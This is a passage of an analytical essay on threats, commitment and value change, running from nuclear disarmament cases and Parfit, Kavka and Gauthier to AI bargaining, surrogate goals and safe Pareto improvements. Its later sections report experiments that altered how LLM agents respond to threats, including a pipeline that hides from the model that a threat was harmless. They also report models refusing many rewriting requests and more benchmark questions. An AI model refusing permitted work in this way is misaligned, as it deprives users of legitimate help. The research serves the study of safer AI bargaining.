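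The intervention was not a late preventive strike, because its stated purpose was to protect civilians and Libya no longer had a nuclear programme to destroy. Keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi, since Libya was far from having a bomb in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011. But North Korea's complaint has some merit, because when Western policy changed, Libya could not quickly recover what it had given up. Value change would have carried a similar risk. It might have removed Western governments' fear of Libyan weapons, but they could still have found another reason to attack.

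### South Africa

By 1989 South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that year, soon ordered them dismantled. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the weapons in March 1993. His government then gave international inspectors wide access to sites and records, and the inspectors found no sign that it had kept a weapon.

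By the time de Klerk gave the order, the weapons had lost much of their purpose. The government had feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, but Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was about to become independent and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and many observers suspect that his government also didn't want a future black-led government to inherit the bomb. None of these motives required a change in final goals. There is little sign that an adversary was preparing to attack South Africa over its weapons in 1989, so the order was not a response to a threat of preventive attack.

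The aims of the South African state changed later, when the 1994 election brought Nelson Mandela's African National Congress to power. In a 1992 referendum, white voters had backed the negotiations that led to this election by more than two to one. Many of them presumably expected to keep more of what they valued through a settlement than through continued unrest and sanctions. This comes closer to Miller and colleagues' first condition than the dismantling does, because people judged by their existing values that a state with different aims would serve them better.

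The new government kept its predecessor's policy of nuclear disarmament, but it also kept roughly 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, and resisted American requests to give it up. Nobody threatened to attack South Africa over it. Israel and the United States did attack Iran, whose stock was larger but less highly enriched. Inspectors had access to the uranium in both countries before the attacks, so access alone does not explain the difference. Other governments may have trusted South Africa's new aims, but South Africa had also closed its enrichment plants, and it had no enemy as worried about it as Israel was about Iran.

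## Preferences that make a threat unprofitable

Friendlier aims can remove an adversary's reason for a preventive strike, but a victim deters an extortionist such as Angelo by being clearly unwilling to give in.

Once someone has made a threat, giving in often leaves the victim better off than refusing. A victim who only plans to refuse will be tempted to change his mind, and the extortionist knows it. To be safe, the victim has to become someone who really would refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can do this, and about whether refusing would be rational once the threat was made.

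### The armed robber and the coconut

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a robber who breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber threatens to start shooting the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens the safe within five minutes. Opening the safe is dangerous because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them from giving the police his license plate number. Refusing is also dangerous because he may kill one child to show that he is serious about killing the others.

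The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some. Soon he is reeling about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to go on. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he now seems unlikely to write down a number plate. The owner might hurt his children while drugged, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he faced before.

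Parfit concludes that it was rational for the owner to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Some philosophers hold that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, acting on it cannot be irrational. The owner is a counterexample, because it would be irrational for him to sober up while the robber is in the house, but his drugged behaviour is irrational too.

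The drug may not change the owner's values. He still says he loves his children, but what he wants no longer guides what he does. The effect is closer to throwing away the key to the safe, which would also leave him unable to comply.

In another of Parfit's cases, two people share a desert island and neither can deceive the other. One has made himself a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and he has a bomb that could destroy the island. He forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to explode it. The slave can't kill his master, because the bomb goes off unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can become a "threat-ignorer" by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. The master can see the change and stops threatening, because carrying out an ignored threat would kill them both.

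Then the master forgets that the other man has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut the man has just picked. The man refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer, because this was almost certain to end his wretched slavery at a small risk, but that the refusal itself was irrational, because it was disastrous for him and better for no one.

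### Intending what one would not want to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examined the same difficulty for a country that makes a threat to protect itself. A small country may deter an invasion if it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. Kavka's main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the enemy attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

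Kavka puts the problem in moral terms:

1. It is right to form the intention, because it will very probably prevent a catastrophe and the nation will probably never have to act on it.
2. It would be wrong to carry the intention out, and the nation knows this.
3. A rational and morally good agent cannot intend to do something that it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to do.
4. So such an agent can form the intention only by becoming less rational or less good.

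The fourth step leads Kavka to conclude that a good person may have a duty to corrupt himself. That person has to start a process that he expects to change his values, such as a re-education programme, because pledging to retaliate isn't enough. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who goes to a good college in the hope of picking up his classmates' habits. A government can also hand the decision to a vengeful officer or an automatic device, but if neither is available, the government itself has to become willing to retaliate.

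Kavka argues that an agent can try to change while also bluffing, which might seem easier. When the possible disaster is large enough, he says, even a small chance of a real change is worth having. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, since a person who does what is justified keeps his integrity. Kavka answers that someone can act rightly now in a way that makes him a worse person later.

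The difficulty remains if one leaves morality out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, recalls a later puzzle of Kavka's in which someone offers a million dollars to anyone who intends tonight to drink a nauseating poison tomorrow. The money depends only on the intention. There will be no reason to drink tomorrow, and a person who knows this will find it hard to form the intention tonight. Similarly, a victim may want to be resolved to refuse an extortionist but can foresee that refusing would be a mistake if the resolve failed to prevent the threat.

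### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the threat

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out such an intention could be rational. He reasoned that having the intention is rational because it serves the agent's aims, and that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. He concluded that the act must be rational too, even if it no longer does the agent any good. On this view, a rational agent adopts the policy that best serves its aims and then acts on it without deciding again. Dworkin (1985) takes a similar view of the moral question in *Nuclear Intentions*, holding that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

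Mark Vorobej objected that this argument is self-defeating. Retaliation is the best policy before an attack, but once an attack has happened, the best policy is to hold back because there is nothing left to deter. A rational agent would therefore switch policies, and since it can foresee this, it could not have intended to retaliate.

Gauthier answered that the agent should not recalculate, because it had already allowed for the chance of failure when it adopted the policy. MacIntosh thinks this fails because the circumstances have changed. When the agent adopted the policy, it could still hope to prevent an attack, but once the attack has come, retaliation can only add to the harm. The agent could make its threat credible by making itself unable to reconsider, as if it had a doomsday machine in its head, but then it would not be choosing to retaliate when the attack came.

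Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, makes a similar point about punishment. Some legal philosophers argue that if it is permissible to set up a machine that automatically punishes wrongdoers, it is also permissible to inflict the same punishment by hand. Finkelstein replies that setting up the machine takes only one decision, made while the threat may still work, whereas a person punishing by hand has to decide again after the threat has failed.

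Gauthier later adopted a stricter test. According to MacIntosh (2022), his 1994 article held that it is never rational for an agent to act on an intention if they expect this to leave them worse off than if they had never formed it. Keeping a burdensome promise can pass this test, since without the promise the agent might have missed a valuable agreement. Refusing an extortionist usually fails it, because a victim who had never resolved to refuse would have paid and escaped the punishment. Finkelstein tries to extend Gauthier's account of promises to threats, but accepts that this won't persuade anyone who rejects that account.

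### Choosing what to want

MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier and his critics wrongly took the agent's preferences as fixed. Suppose a nation wants only to minimise harm. It may best achieve this by coming to want retaliation above everything else if an enemy attacks. It can then sincerely intend to retaliate, and if an attack came, retaliating would be rational because it would be what the nation most wanted. The old preferences justify the change, as Miller and colleagues' first condition for rewriting a utility function requires.

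Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis had rejected a version of this idea because an agent that merely adds a desire to retaliate still has its other desires, and these may outweigh the new one after an attack. MacIntosh answers that the agent has to revise its whole set of preferences, so that nothing outweighs retaliation once an attack has happened. The agent will then have no reason to change back, because it will judge changing back by its new preferences.

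A person can sometimes satisfy a preference by giving it up. MacIntosh imagines being offered something he badly wants, on condition that he comes to want very badly not to have it. Changing gets him what he originally wanted if his aim was to own the thing, but not if his aim was to enjoy owning it. Similarly, people who leave money to their families want something to happen when they will no longer be there to want it.

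Kavka's re-education programme and MacIntosh's revision of preferences both involve value change as defined here, whereas Gauthier keeps the agent's preferences fixed. MacIntosh's proposal explains how a rational agent could refuse when the time came, but it doesn't make the refusal any less harmful by the agent's old values. If the man on Parfit's island had come to prefer death to giving in, he could have refused without being irrational, but he might still have died over the coconut. MacIntosh also doesn't explain how people could revise their preferences so thoroughly, and Kavka's re-education might take years.

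### Why others have to see the change

A preference for refusing protects a victim only if it influences the extortionist before he makes his threat. Economists have studied this condition by asking which preferences would spread through a population. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled people who meet in random pairs and act on their preferences, while material payoffs determine which preferences become more common.

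When people can see each other's preferences, an outcome that wastes material payoff cannot last. Newcomers who treat the existing population as everyone else does, but cooperate with one another, will do better. When nobody can see anyone's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could get a higher material payoff by acting differently. Unusual preferences cannot influence how others respond in this case, so they bring no advantage if they make people act against their material interests.

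In a small extortion game, each victim owns something worth 10. The extortionist demands 4 and always destroys the item if the victim refuses, which costs the extortionist 3. An ordinary victim pays and keeps 6, while an unyielding victim would rather lose all 10 than pay.

If a share *u* of victims is unyielding and the extortionist can't tell which they are, threatening someone at random brings him an average of 4(1 − *u*) − 3*u*, or 4 − 7*u*. He makes threats as long as *u* is below 4/7, about 57 percent. The table gives each victim's material payoff.

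| What the extortionist knows | Ordinary victim | Unyielding victim |
|---|---|---|
| He can tell them apart | 6 | 10 |
| He can't, and under 57% are unyielding | 6 | 0 |
| He can't, and over 57% are unyielding | 10 | 10 |

Victims who refuse to give in do better than ordinary victims only when the extortionist can tell them apart. If he can't, and only a few victims are unyielding, those few suffer terribly without deterring him. If a large majority were unyielding, everyone would be protected, but ordinary victims would be just as safe without the risk that comes with refusing.

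Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the extortionist recognises an unyielding victim with probability *v* and otherwise mistakes him for an ordinary one. Being unyielding is then worth 10*v*, which is more than 6 if *v* is above 60 percent. A government that says it never pays ransoms faces the same problem, because kidnappers who suspect that it pays in secret will keep taking hostages.

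### When neither side will yield

Refusing to yield can also help against an enemy who takes a little at a time. MacIntosh, in *We Have Met the Grey Zone and He is Us*, imagines a thief who steals one penny after another. No single penny is worth responding to, but the thief will eventually take everything. MacIntosh suggests that the victim can choose what to care about, and so have a reason to draw a firm line where nothing in the situation marks one.

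The victim could instead stop minding the thefts, but this new attitude would be an adaptive preference of the kind Elster described. MacIntosh compares it to telling someone that you will cut off his arm but he needn't worry, because he will get used to it.

MacIntosh recognises that if both sides draw firm lines, they may end up in an escalating game of chicken. Each tries to make the other back down, and both suffer badly if neither does.

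Suppose two parties have to divide 100, and each is either flexible or insists on 80. Two flexible parties get 50 each. If only one insists, it gets 80 and the flexible party accepts 20. If both insist, they can't agree and both get nothing.

Each party would like to be the only one who insists. If the other party insists with probability *h*, insisting is worth 80(1 − *h*) and staying flexible is worth 50 − 30*h*. The two values are equal when *h* is 60 percent. If each party insists with that probability and neither can see what the other is doing, they clash 36 percent of the time. Each then expects 32, although each could have had 50 if they had agreed to stay flexible.

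Letting the other side see one's preferences can prevent a clash only if that side learns of them while it can still adapt, which gives each side a reason to commit first. Parfit says that the master on the island was foolish not to threaten in advance to ignore any change in his slave's dispositions. If he had, the slave might have killed them both much sooner by becoming a threat-ignorer.

### When to make a final commitment

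A 2026 online post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, examines this problem for artificial agents that could make commitments that people cannot. Such a commitment may include changing the agent's own values. In the post's qualitative model, two agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them over a resource.

The model divides the two agents' interaction at a time T, when both first know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs state their demands and what each will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its stated policy, which may mean leaving the resource alone or fighting.

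Before T, each agent can make a commitment, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Programs can also respond to each other. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would accept, and otherwise take no less than half.

Alice has good reason to delay her final commitment. She may learn more about Bob, think of a better strategy, or become able to make a conditional commitment she can't make now. In the 100-unit example, a party that waits to see the other's demand can at least take 20 and avoid a clash.

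But if Bob expects Alice to wait and adapt, he can demand 80. She can discourage this by making a partial commitment early, such as to accept no less than 40. If Bob learns of this in time, he knows that demanding 80 will get him nothing and that he can have at most 60. If both set their minimum at 40, they can still agree on any division from 40–60 to 60–40, but if both set it at 51, they can't agree on any division.

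Alice might also close her information channel, to show Bob that he can't influence her by committing first. She could then avoid reacting to his demands until she could commit to the program she wanted. Bob might do the same, and they might end up with incompatible demands.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information about its strength or aims. It leaves out reputation because only two agents interact. But the agents may wrongly predict each other's commitments, so they can clash even if neither wants to.

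In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader suggests letting overlapping demands reduce both sides' shares without wiping them out. Suppose both sides demand 51 of 100 units. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49, plus half a unit for every unit its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, which is much better than nothing.

The remedy works only for small overlaps. If both parties demand *d* under this rule, each gets 200 − 3*d*, or nothing once *d* exceeds about 67, so two parties that each insist on 80 would still destroy everything.

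### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A party that resolves to ignore threats first has to tell them apart from warnings. Parfit defines the two much as Schelling does: carrying out a threat would hurt the speaker as well as the listener, while carrying out a warning would hurt only the listener. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the borrower pays is giving a warning, because repossession recovers some of its money. A borrower who mistakes this for a threat and ignores it will probably lose the house.

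Hard bargains are more difficult to classify. Parfit's examples of threats include a partner who says he won't cooperate unless he gets the largest share of the benefits. Cooperation might be impossible without him, and he might sincerely believe he deserves more. If both partners have resolved never to give in to threats, each may see the other's demand as a threat and their own as fair.

States may not agree on the rules for deciding what is fair. MacIntosh suggests that some apparent attacks are moves in a negotiation that has not yet produced any rules. His example is capitalist and communist countries in conflict over who owns intellectual property. An unyielding response to such a move could start a fight over something the two sides might have settled.

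An extortionist can also make his threat count as a warning by Parfit's test by making himself enjoy punishing people who refuse, because carrying out the threat is then no longer bad for him. The victim could adopt a policy of refusing whenever the extortionist acquired this taste in order to extract concessions. But the extortionist could resolve to ignore that policy, and the two would again be racing to commit first.

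### Giving in some of the time

Online discussions of decision theory include a proposal for making unfair demands unprofitable without always refusing them. The party facing such a demand gives in with a probability just low enough that the other side would have done better on average by asking for a fair share.

Suppose the party thinks 50 out of 100 is fair, but the other side demands 80. If the party accepts with a probability slightly below 50/80, or 62.5 percent, the other side gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it has no reason to make the demand. If it makes the demand anyway, the party gets about 12.5 on average, whereas a firm refusal would leave the party with nothing.

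The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreements. If the other side sincerely thinks it deserves 60, the party accepts the demand slightly less than five-sixths of the time, so most negotiations still succeed.

In the extortion game, if the victim gives in with probability *p*, the threat is worth 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) to the extortionist, which is negative when *p* is below 3/7, about 43 percent. If the extortionist threatens by mistake, a victim who gives in 42 percent of the time keeps about 2.5 on average, while one who never gives in keeps nothing. On Parfit's island, such a policy would have given both men some chance of surviving their dispute over the coconut.

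However, the victim needs to know roughly how much the extortionist would lose by carrying out the threat. If he would lose only 1 by punishing a refusal, the victim would have to give in less than 20 percent of the time, and still giving in 42 percent of the time would make threats profitable.

The other side could also exploit repeated offers by first demanding 80 and, if the party refused, offering an even split. If the party always accepted this second offer, the other side would average about 69. To prevent this, the party could accept the first demand less often or sometimes refuse the even split. But it might then reject an offer that the other side had improved for a good reason, such as learning that the deal was worth more than expected.

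The rule also has the problem that Kavka identified. Once the extortionist has made his threat, giving in for certain leaves the victim with 6, while following the rule is worth only about 2.5. The rule works only if the victim would still follow it at that point and the extortionist can see this beforehand.

The rule doesn't help against a purely preventive threat, because the adversary gains by carrying it out whether or not the other party would give in.

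## Surrogate goals

A victim who refuses to give in may still lose everything if the extortionist carries out the threat. A surrogate goal could make that outcome harmless. It is a new goal, previously unimportant to the agent, that draws threats away from what the agent already cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the centre, which studies conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

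### Threatening a platinum sphere

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore gives herself a strong desire that nobody make a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob knows this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he makes the sphere, she will be horrified, but she will have lost nothing by her original values.

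The new desire does not make Alice harder to threaten. Ideally she pays as often as she would have under a death threat, so Bob has no reason to object to the change. If she resisted threats outright, he would lose money, and he might punish people for trying to resist. Baumann points out that he would aim such punishment at a victim's original goals, since only that could deter someone who had not yet adopted new ones.

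In the earlier extortion game, the victim owns an item worth 10, and the extortionist demands 4 and would lose 3 by destroying it. Suppose the victim gives in 70 percent of the time. The victim then keeps 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average, and the extortionist makes 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. Now suppose the victim comes to dislike the extortionist burning 3 of his own money as much as losing the item. If the extortionist threatens that instead, the victim gives in just as often and he still makes 1.9. But judged by the original values, the victim now keeps all 10 after a refusal and averages 4.2 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2.

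This is value change as defined here, because Alice actually comes to want something new. Someone who acts through an agent could instead keep their own values unchanged and give the surrogate goal only to the agent.

### Choosing a surrogate

The surrogate should almost never matter outside a threat, because otherwise Alice would waste her time guarding platinum. Baumann suggests a desire that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat, although Alice would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade. The surrogate should also be unrelated to her original goals. If she chose to care about preventing murder, Bob could attack both goals with one death threat. He might also raise the stakes by threatening both to kill her and to make the sphere. It would be safer for her to mind larger spheres more, so that he could raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger one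 instead.

Bob also has to believe that Alice cares. She could pretend, but if he noticed, he would threaten her life instead. Once she has changed, she has a reason to hide it, because nobody will threaten to make a sphere unless they know she minds. So it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, also notes that a surrogate goal is hard to demonstrate to others. People learn what others want largely by watching what they do, such as taking care to avoid death, but an ideal surrogate goal has no effect on ordinary behaviour. Alice could prove that she cares about preventing spheres by spending some of her money on it, but this would leave less for her other aims. AI systems might avoid this sacrifice if others could inspect their goals directly.

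Yudkowsky doubts that the new goal would last. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them against her. Baumann answers that she could also come to value keeping her new goals, though he is unsure how best to arrange this. An agent that chooses a policy in advance and sticks to it, much as Gauthier recommends, would not need new values. It would adopt a policy of taking threats against spheres seriously because that policy served its original goals.

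### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. To tell whether an agreement is one, the parties usually need to know what would have happened without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for agreements that don't require this knowledge. In its setting, people send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

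The main example involves two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission, which can demand the desert or hold back. By default, both commissions will raise an army whatever they decide, because an armed neighbour could invade a country without one. The table gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second country demands | Second country holds back |
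|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| First country holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries do not know what their commissions will choose, but they agree to instruct the commissions to raise no army and to make any demand by sending only the country's leader. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. The countries also instruct the commissions to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3 to each side, perhaps by setting the commissions' pay accordingly. The commissions therefore face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices. The only difference for the countries is that each gets 1 instead of −3 when both demand the desert.

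If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash one time in sixteen, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If each demands it half the time, the average rises from 0 to 1. The countries can sign the agreement without knowing which frequency is right.

This reasoning assumes that the representatives never choose an option when a different one would be better regardless of what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5.

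*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the definition to any change in strategy that guarantees such an improvement. The broader definition includes "renegotiation", in which computer programs bargain as they otherwise would but replace a failed outcome with one that is better for both sides. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of AI systems that honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

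There may be several safe improvements, and each side may prefer a different one. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) studied this using 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size. Safe improvements were more common and larger when the players could pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because the players could shift the gains between themselves.

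### The cost of not knowing the threatener's costs

Alice wants Bob to have only a slight preference for threatening the sphere, because an easier threat gives him more power over her. He may know things that she doesn't, such as how his associates would react to a murder. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) works out how much worse off her uncertainty makes her.

Let *θ*ₒ be Bob's payoff from carrying out a threat against Alice's original goal, and *θ*ₛ his payoff from carrying out a threat against the surrogate. A higher number means that the threat is cheaper for him to carry out. Only Bob knows the two numbers, and he threatens the surrogate if *θ*ₛ is higher. If he carries out a threat with probability *p*, and a threat against the original goal would do harm *T*, the surrogate saves Alice on average

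*p* × *T* × P(*θ*ₛ > *θ*ₒ).

In the extortion game, *p* was 0.3, *T* was 10 and the extortionist was certain to choose the surrogate, so the saving was 3.

To estimate the lost bargaining power, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution. This standard formula selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose that having no deal is worth −*αT* to Alice and −*αC* to Bob, where *C* is his cost of carrying out the threat and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the threat's credibility. If Alice pays *R*, she gains *αT* − *R* and Bob gains *αC* + *R*. The product is largest when *R* = *α*(*T* − *C*)/2, so each unit by which Bob's cost falls raises the payment by *α*/2. Alice's expected loss from adopting the surrogate is therefore

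(*α*/2) × E[max(*θ*ₛ − *θ*ₒ, 0)].

Now let *θ*ₒ and *θ*ₛ be independent and normally distributed, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 0 and *m*, so *m* measures how much more attractive the surrogate is to Bob on average. The difference between them has mean *m* and variance 2, which gives

P(*θ*ₛ > *θ*ₒ) = Φ(*m*/√2)

E[max(*θ*ₛ − *θ*ₒ, 0)] = *m*Φ(*m*/√2) + e^(−*m*²/4)/√π,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

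| *m* | Chance that Bob threatens the surrogate | Term for lost bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 |

If Alice knew Bob's costs, a tiny concession would redirect his threats. She doesn't, so a larger concession improves her chances. Raising *m* from 0 to 1 increases the chance of success by 26 percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 16 points and costs more. If *α* is 1 and Bob carries out 5 percent of his threats, the first increase is worthwhile only if *T* is above about 24 standard deviations of Bob's costs, and the second only if *T* is above about 53. Making the surrogate very attractive to threateners therefore makes more sense for possible catastrophes than for ordinary losses.

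The trade-off is much milder if the two threats tend to be easy or hard to carry out for the same reasons. With a correlation of 0.9 between *θ*ₒ and *θ*ₛ, setting *m* to 0.5 gives an 87 percent chance of success, and the loss term is only 0.53. This supports Baumann's advice to choose a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal. A platinum sphere is a poor choice by this standard, since advances in mining could make it cheap to produce without making murder any easier.

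### Surrogate goals for language models

Burning money is a more practical surrogate, because a threatener can threaten to burn as much money as the ordinary threat would have cost. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to both kinds of threat the same way. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

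They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will pay to spread rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore. The researchers compared four methods:

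1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
3. A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. Each step was a separate conversation.
4. A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

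The separate conversations keep the model from knowing, when it decides, that the original threat was harmless. Otherwise it might be less willing to give in.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested. However, GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that the three-step procedure produced valid results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

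Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether the models acted differently when money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire. They wrote 1,216 such scenarios. The three-step procedure changed the models' probability of acting to save the money by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The change was just over 5 points for the simple prompt when models reasoned in writing first, about 9 for fine-tuned models, and more than 10 for the simple prompt without written reasoning. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on standard tests of ability, mainly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favoured the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

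These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so newer models might follow the simple prompt better. The default behaviour also needed much adjustment. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers added detailed instructions on when to give in.

The experiments also did not include a threatener who could choose between an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money. If a model responds equally to both, a threatener has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, while the Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate.

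### Would harmless conflict make people bolder?

A critic of surrogate goals argued in an online report that people who know a conflict will be harmless have a reason to be more aggressive. In the critic's example, a merchant sends caravans past bandits. Against bandits with real guns, a caravan gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting, so it should give in. Suppose caravans then promise to treat water guns like real ones, and some bandits switch to water guns. Against a water gun, a caravan gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. Once more than half the bandits have switched, the merchant does better by telling every caravan to resist, so bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns.

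Nobody has to plan this. If some caravans happen to resist more than others, their owners will make more money, and resistance may spread.

A commenter replied that the merchant should make a stronger promise, which is to work out what the caravans would do if water guns did not exist and have them do that. The bandits should put away their real guns only in return for this promise. The critic accepted the point but could not see how a person would make such a commitment, since a world without water guns might have had a very different history. The critic thought it might be more feasible for advanced AI systems.

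A co-author of the 2021 paper replied that the team knew about the problem and that it need not arise in every setting. An agent that changes its values immediately will make all its later decisions by the new values, so it will not become careless about the surrogate. People who negotiate through lawyers could sign contracts that pay the lawyers as if the harmful outcomes were still possible. This would give the lawyers a reason to ignore a client who begged them to be tougher, although clients might hire tougher lawyers in the first place.

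The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the problem as an open research question and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It considers two possible safeguards. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the agreement. The stronger one requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60 percent of a resource in either case, but would have demanded 50 if it had not expected the other side to join, meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. If the stronger safeguard is necessary, an agent may need to adopt its surrogate goal before it settles on any demands, so that it has something to lose when it chooses them.

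Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a way to keep conflict as bad for the players as before without wasting anything. In their version of the game of chicken, two players who both dare get −9 each, while every other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They agree to play a symbolic version first. If both dare in it, they choose a real outcome worth 6 and pay 24 to an outsider, so each still ends up with −9 and has no reason to be bolder. The outsider pays in advance for the right to this money. If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds, which the players share. But the players must be able to afford the payment, and few governments could pay an outsider the equivalent of a lost war.

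In the online report, the critic also worried that an agent might waste effort protecting its surrogate, for instance by campaigning to ban water guns. The critic added that parties would still have to bargain over which safe improvement to adopt. The co-author considered the need to bargain a limitation and not an objection, because in the kinds of conflict that inspired surrogate goals, any fully efficient agreement would greatly improve the worst outcome.

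### Why surrogates do little against a preventive threat

Surrogate goals can replace only harm that a threatener does because the victim minds it. Bob gets nothing from Alice's death itself, so a sphere serves him just as well. The bandits want the caravan's goods themselves, so no surrogate can replace them.

An adversary that fears a rising rival wants the rival to be weaker. Bombing a weapons plant would weaken it, but burning the money the raid would have cost would not, no matter how much the rival has come to dislike the burning of money. The rival might become less frightening if it adopted some of the adversary's aims, but this new dislike leaves its other aims unchanged.

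A surrogate threat might still help deter the rival from crossing the threshold. But if the rival crossed anyway, an adversary that burned its money would be poorer and still face a stronger rival, so it would keep its bombers ready and have good reason to use them. When a state both fears its rival's weapons and demands territory, a surrogate could make only the threat behind the territorial demand less harmful.

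A simulated war looks more promising because the loser gives up something real, but it would run into the commitment problem again. In Powell's example of two states dividing a territory, war is worth 0.48 to one and 0.32 to the other. Honouring the result of a simulated war with the same odds would be worth 0.6 and 0.4. But a rising state that lost the simulation would keep its army and could take the territory back once it was strong enough.

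## When waiting is better and when changing values is better

Surrogate goals and refusing to yield help mainly against extortion. A party that faces a preventive threat, and doesn't want to fight or stay weak permanently, has to choose between waiting and changing its values. The running example shows when each is better. The party still gets 1 per period below the threshold, 3 above it and nothing after a strike, with a discount factor of 0.9.

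### A comparison in numbers

Suppose the party doesn't know when the threat will lapse. At the start of each new period, the adversary strikes the waiting party with probability *s*. If it holds back, its ability to strike lapses with probability *q*, and the party crosses safely. Otherwise the party waits again. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier examples.)

Let *V* be the value of waiting. The party gets 1 now. In the next period its prospects are worth 30 if the threat has lapsed, *V* if it is still waiting and 0 if the adversary has struck. So

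*V* = 1 + 0.9(1 − *s*)*q* × 30 + 0.9(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)*V*,

and collecting the terms in *V* gives

*V* = [1 + 0.9(1 − *s*)*q* × 30] / [1 − 0.9(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)].

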